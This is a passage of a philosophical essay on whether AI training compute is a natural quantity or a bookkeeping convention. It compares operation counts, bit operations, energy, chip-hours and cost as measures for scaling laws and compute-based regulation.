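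Lewis also links naturalness to causes. When butter melts in a hot pan, the motion of the pan's molecules causes the melting. We could describe a second event, in which the pan contains "whatever plays the role of heat", but Lewis denies that this is a further cause, because too many different things could play that role. Using 10²⁴ operations for training is similar. Many combinations of model size and data use that many operations, and some of them produce poor models. The updates that training tokens make to the parameters cause a low loss. Operations matter because the updates require them, but operations that recompute activations make no difference to the loss.

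Researchers could define "effective compute" by weighting each format and architecture so that the loss follows a single power law across all runs. This would avoid these problems, but the law would be true by construction. The weights would be informative only if researchers fitted them to one set of runs and used them to predict others, as Kumar and colleagues did when they checked their discounts on larger models.

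Some philosophers reject the distinction between natural and unnatural properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* describes their objection that the distinction projects human interests onto the world. If they are right, neither training compute nor mass is natural. We would still need to explain why mass keeps the same value across many ways of measuring it and training compute does not.

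### The argument that compute is bookkeeping

The opposite view also has three premises:

1. Nobody can give a number for training compute without choosing which operations to count and how to weight them.
2. Different reasonable choices give numbers that don't keep a constant ratio.
3. Nothing except our purposes favours one choice over the others.

It would follow that training compute is an accounting figure and that there is no true amount for the rules to capture.

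Little follows from the first premise alone. All measurement involves conventions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* gives the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit as an undisputed example. That choice doesn't make temperature any less real. Counting a multiply-accumulate as one operation or two is the same kind of choice.

The bookkeeping view is strongest on the second premise. Choices such as whether to count total or active parameters don't change every run's compute count by the same factor, so they can change which of two runs is bigger.

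Even so, some of these questions have better and worse answers. If the aim is to count arithmetic, it is a mistake to use total parameters for a mixture-of-experts model or to leave out attention at long contexts. The remaining real choices are whether to include repeated or useless work, which multiplication algorithm to assume, and how to compare number formats.

Mach would have said that only convention could settle these remaining choices. But the disagreement between thermometer fluids remained unsettled until people developed a theory that could settle it, so the third premise might be true only for now. A theory that explained what each operation contributes to learning could provide a principled way to weight formats, or it could show that no fixed weights exist, as in Wang and Mahoney's model.

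### An index that works within a regime

Bridgman's rule for when measurements can share a name suggests a position between the two views. Training compute is well defined where different ways of measuring it agree up to a constant factor. Elsewhere, we shouldn't assume the term refers to one thing.

Operation counts are comparable across training runs under fairly clear conditions. The models should be dense and spend nearly all their arithmetic on matrix products, using the standard multiplication method and similar number formats. Arithmetic should also limit the speed of the chips, so that utilization is similar.

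When training runs share the same precision, hardware and utilization, operation counts, chip-hours and energy differ only by constant factors. For example, if every run uses BF16 on H100s at 35% utilization, 10²⁴ operations take about 800,000 chip-hours and, at 700 watts per chip, about 560 megawatt-hours. A run with twice the operations takes twice the chip-hours and energy, so the choice of measure can't change the exponent of a scaling law or which of two runs is larger.

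*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* gives empirical support for this reading. It notes that studies of scaling laws typically keep the architecture, training data and other factors constant, and that the laws "are not absolute". The fitted form and constants can change with the type of architecture and the range of sizes. So the regularity that seemed to support the view of training compute as a natural quantity holds mostly within a particular type of architecture and range of sizes.

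One objection is that many large models, such as DeepSeek-V3, already fall outside the regime, so an index that works best for the dense BF16 models of a few years ago isn't much help with the runs that concern regulators today. This makes the index less useful, but it doesn't make the description wrong. Chang defends a moderate operationalism on which extending a concept to a new domain takes further work. For compute, that work would be measuring conversion rates between old and new kinds of run.

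The range of conditions in which operation counts are comparable also depends on how precise the comparison has to be. A 10% difference in utilization is negligible when comparing runs that differ in size by a factor of a thousand, but it matters when comparing two architectures that differ by 5%.

### Bit operations, energy, chip-hours and money

If operation counts are an imperfect index, we should ask whether another measure does better by the same standard. A good measure has a definite value, keeps that value when the same run moves to different hardware, and has a stable relationship with the loss.

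| Measure | What we have to specify first | Value when the same run moves to a new chip | Relationship with loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations by the 6ND rule | Which parameters to include | Stays the same | Stable within a regime |
| Bit operations | Which circuit, and which additions | Stays the same if the format does | Understates what narrow formats contribute |
| Energy | Chips only, or cooling and networks too | Changes | Shifts with each generation of chips |
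| Chip-hours | Which chip | Changes | Depends on utilization |
| Money | Prices and date | Changes | Depends on the market |

Bit operations seem more fundamental than floating-point operations because they take the width of each number into account. A BF16 multiplication takes 16 times as many one-bit products as an NVFP4 one. A run with 15% of its operations in BF16 and the rest in NVFP4 therefore uses about 20% as many one-bit products as an all-BF16 run. If we also count the small adders in each multiplier and the addition into an FP32 sum, the figure rises to about a third, so bit operations also depend on choices about what to count. Judging by their loss, such runs seem to have contributed 53% to 80% as much to training as an all-BF16 run. Both bit-operation figures are well below that range, and the plain count, which treats the two runs as equal, is off by a smaller factor.

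Energy is the only measure on the list that is clearly a natural quantity. A joule is the same in a chip, a battery or a falling weight. But energy is a poor variable for a law about loss, because the same training run can use far less energy on newer hardware and produce the same model.

The exponent can change as well. Suppose the energy per operation halves each time the largest training runs grow tenfold. Energy $E$ then grows only as $C^{0.7}$, and a loss that falls as $C^{-0.178}$ falls as about $E^{-0.25}$. The fitted exponent would reflect progress in chip manufacturing as well as progress in training. A quantity can therefore be natural and still be the wrong one for a particular law. Although $6ND$ is just a product of two other numbers, it gives a law that doesn't change when the chips do.

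Chip-hours are easy to record, but they aren't equivalent across chips. At peak rates, one hour on NVIDIA's Rubin equals about 4 hours on an H100 in BF16 and about 9 in FP8. Anyone who converts a mixed-format run into "H100-equivalent" hours must therefore first decide how to compare formats.

Money is the least natural measure, but it may be closest to the limit that developers face. They can spend a budget on more chips, better data or more researchers, and an operation count covers only the first. New York's legislature combined cost and operation counts in the 2025 version of the RAISE Act. But the cost of the same operations depends on when and where the developer buys them. If the price of an H100-hour fell from $3 to $2, a run of 800,000 H100-hours would cost $1.6 million instead of $2.4 million for the same model and arithmetic.
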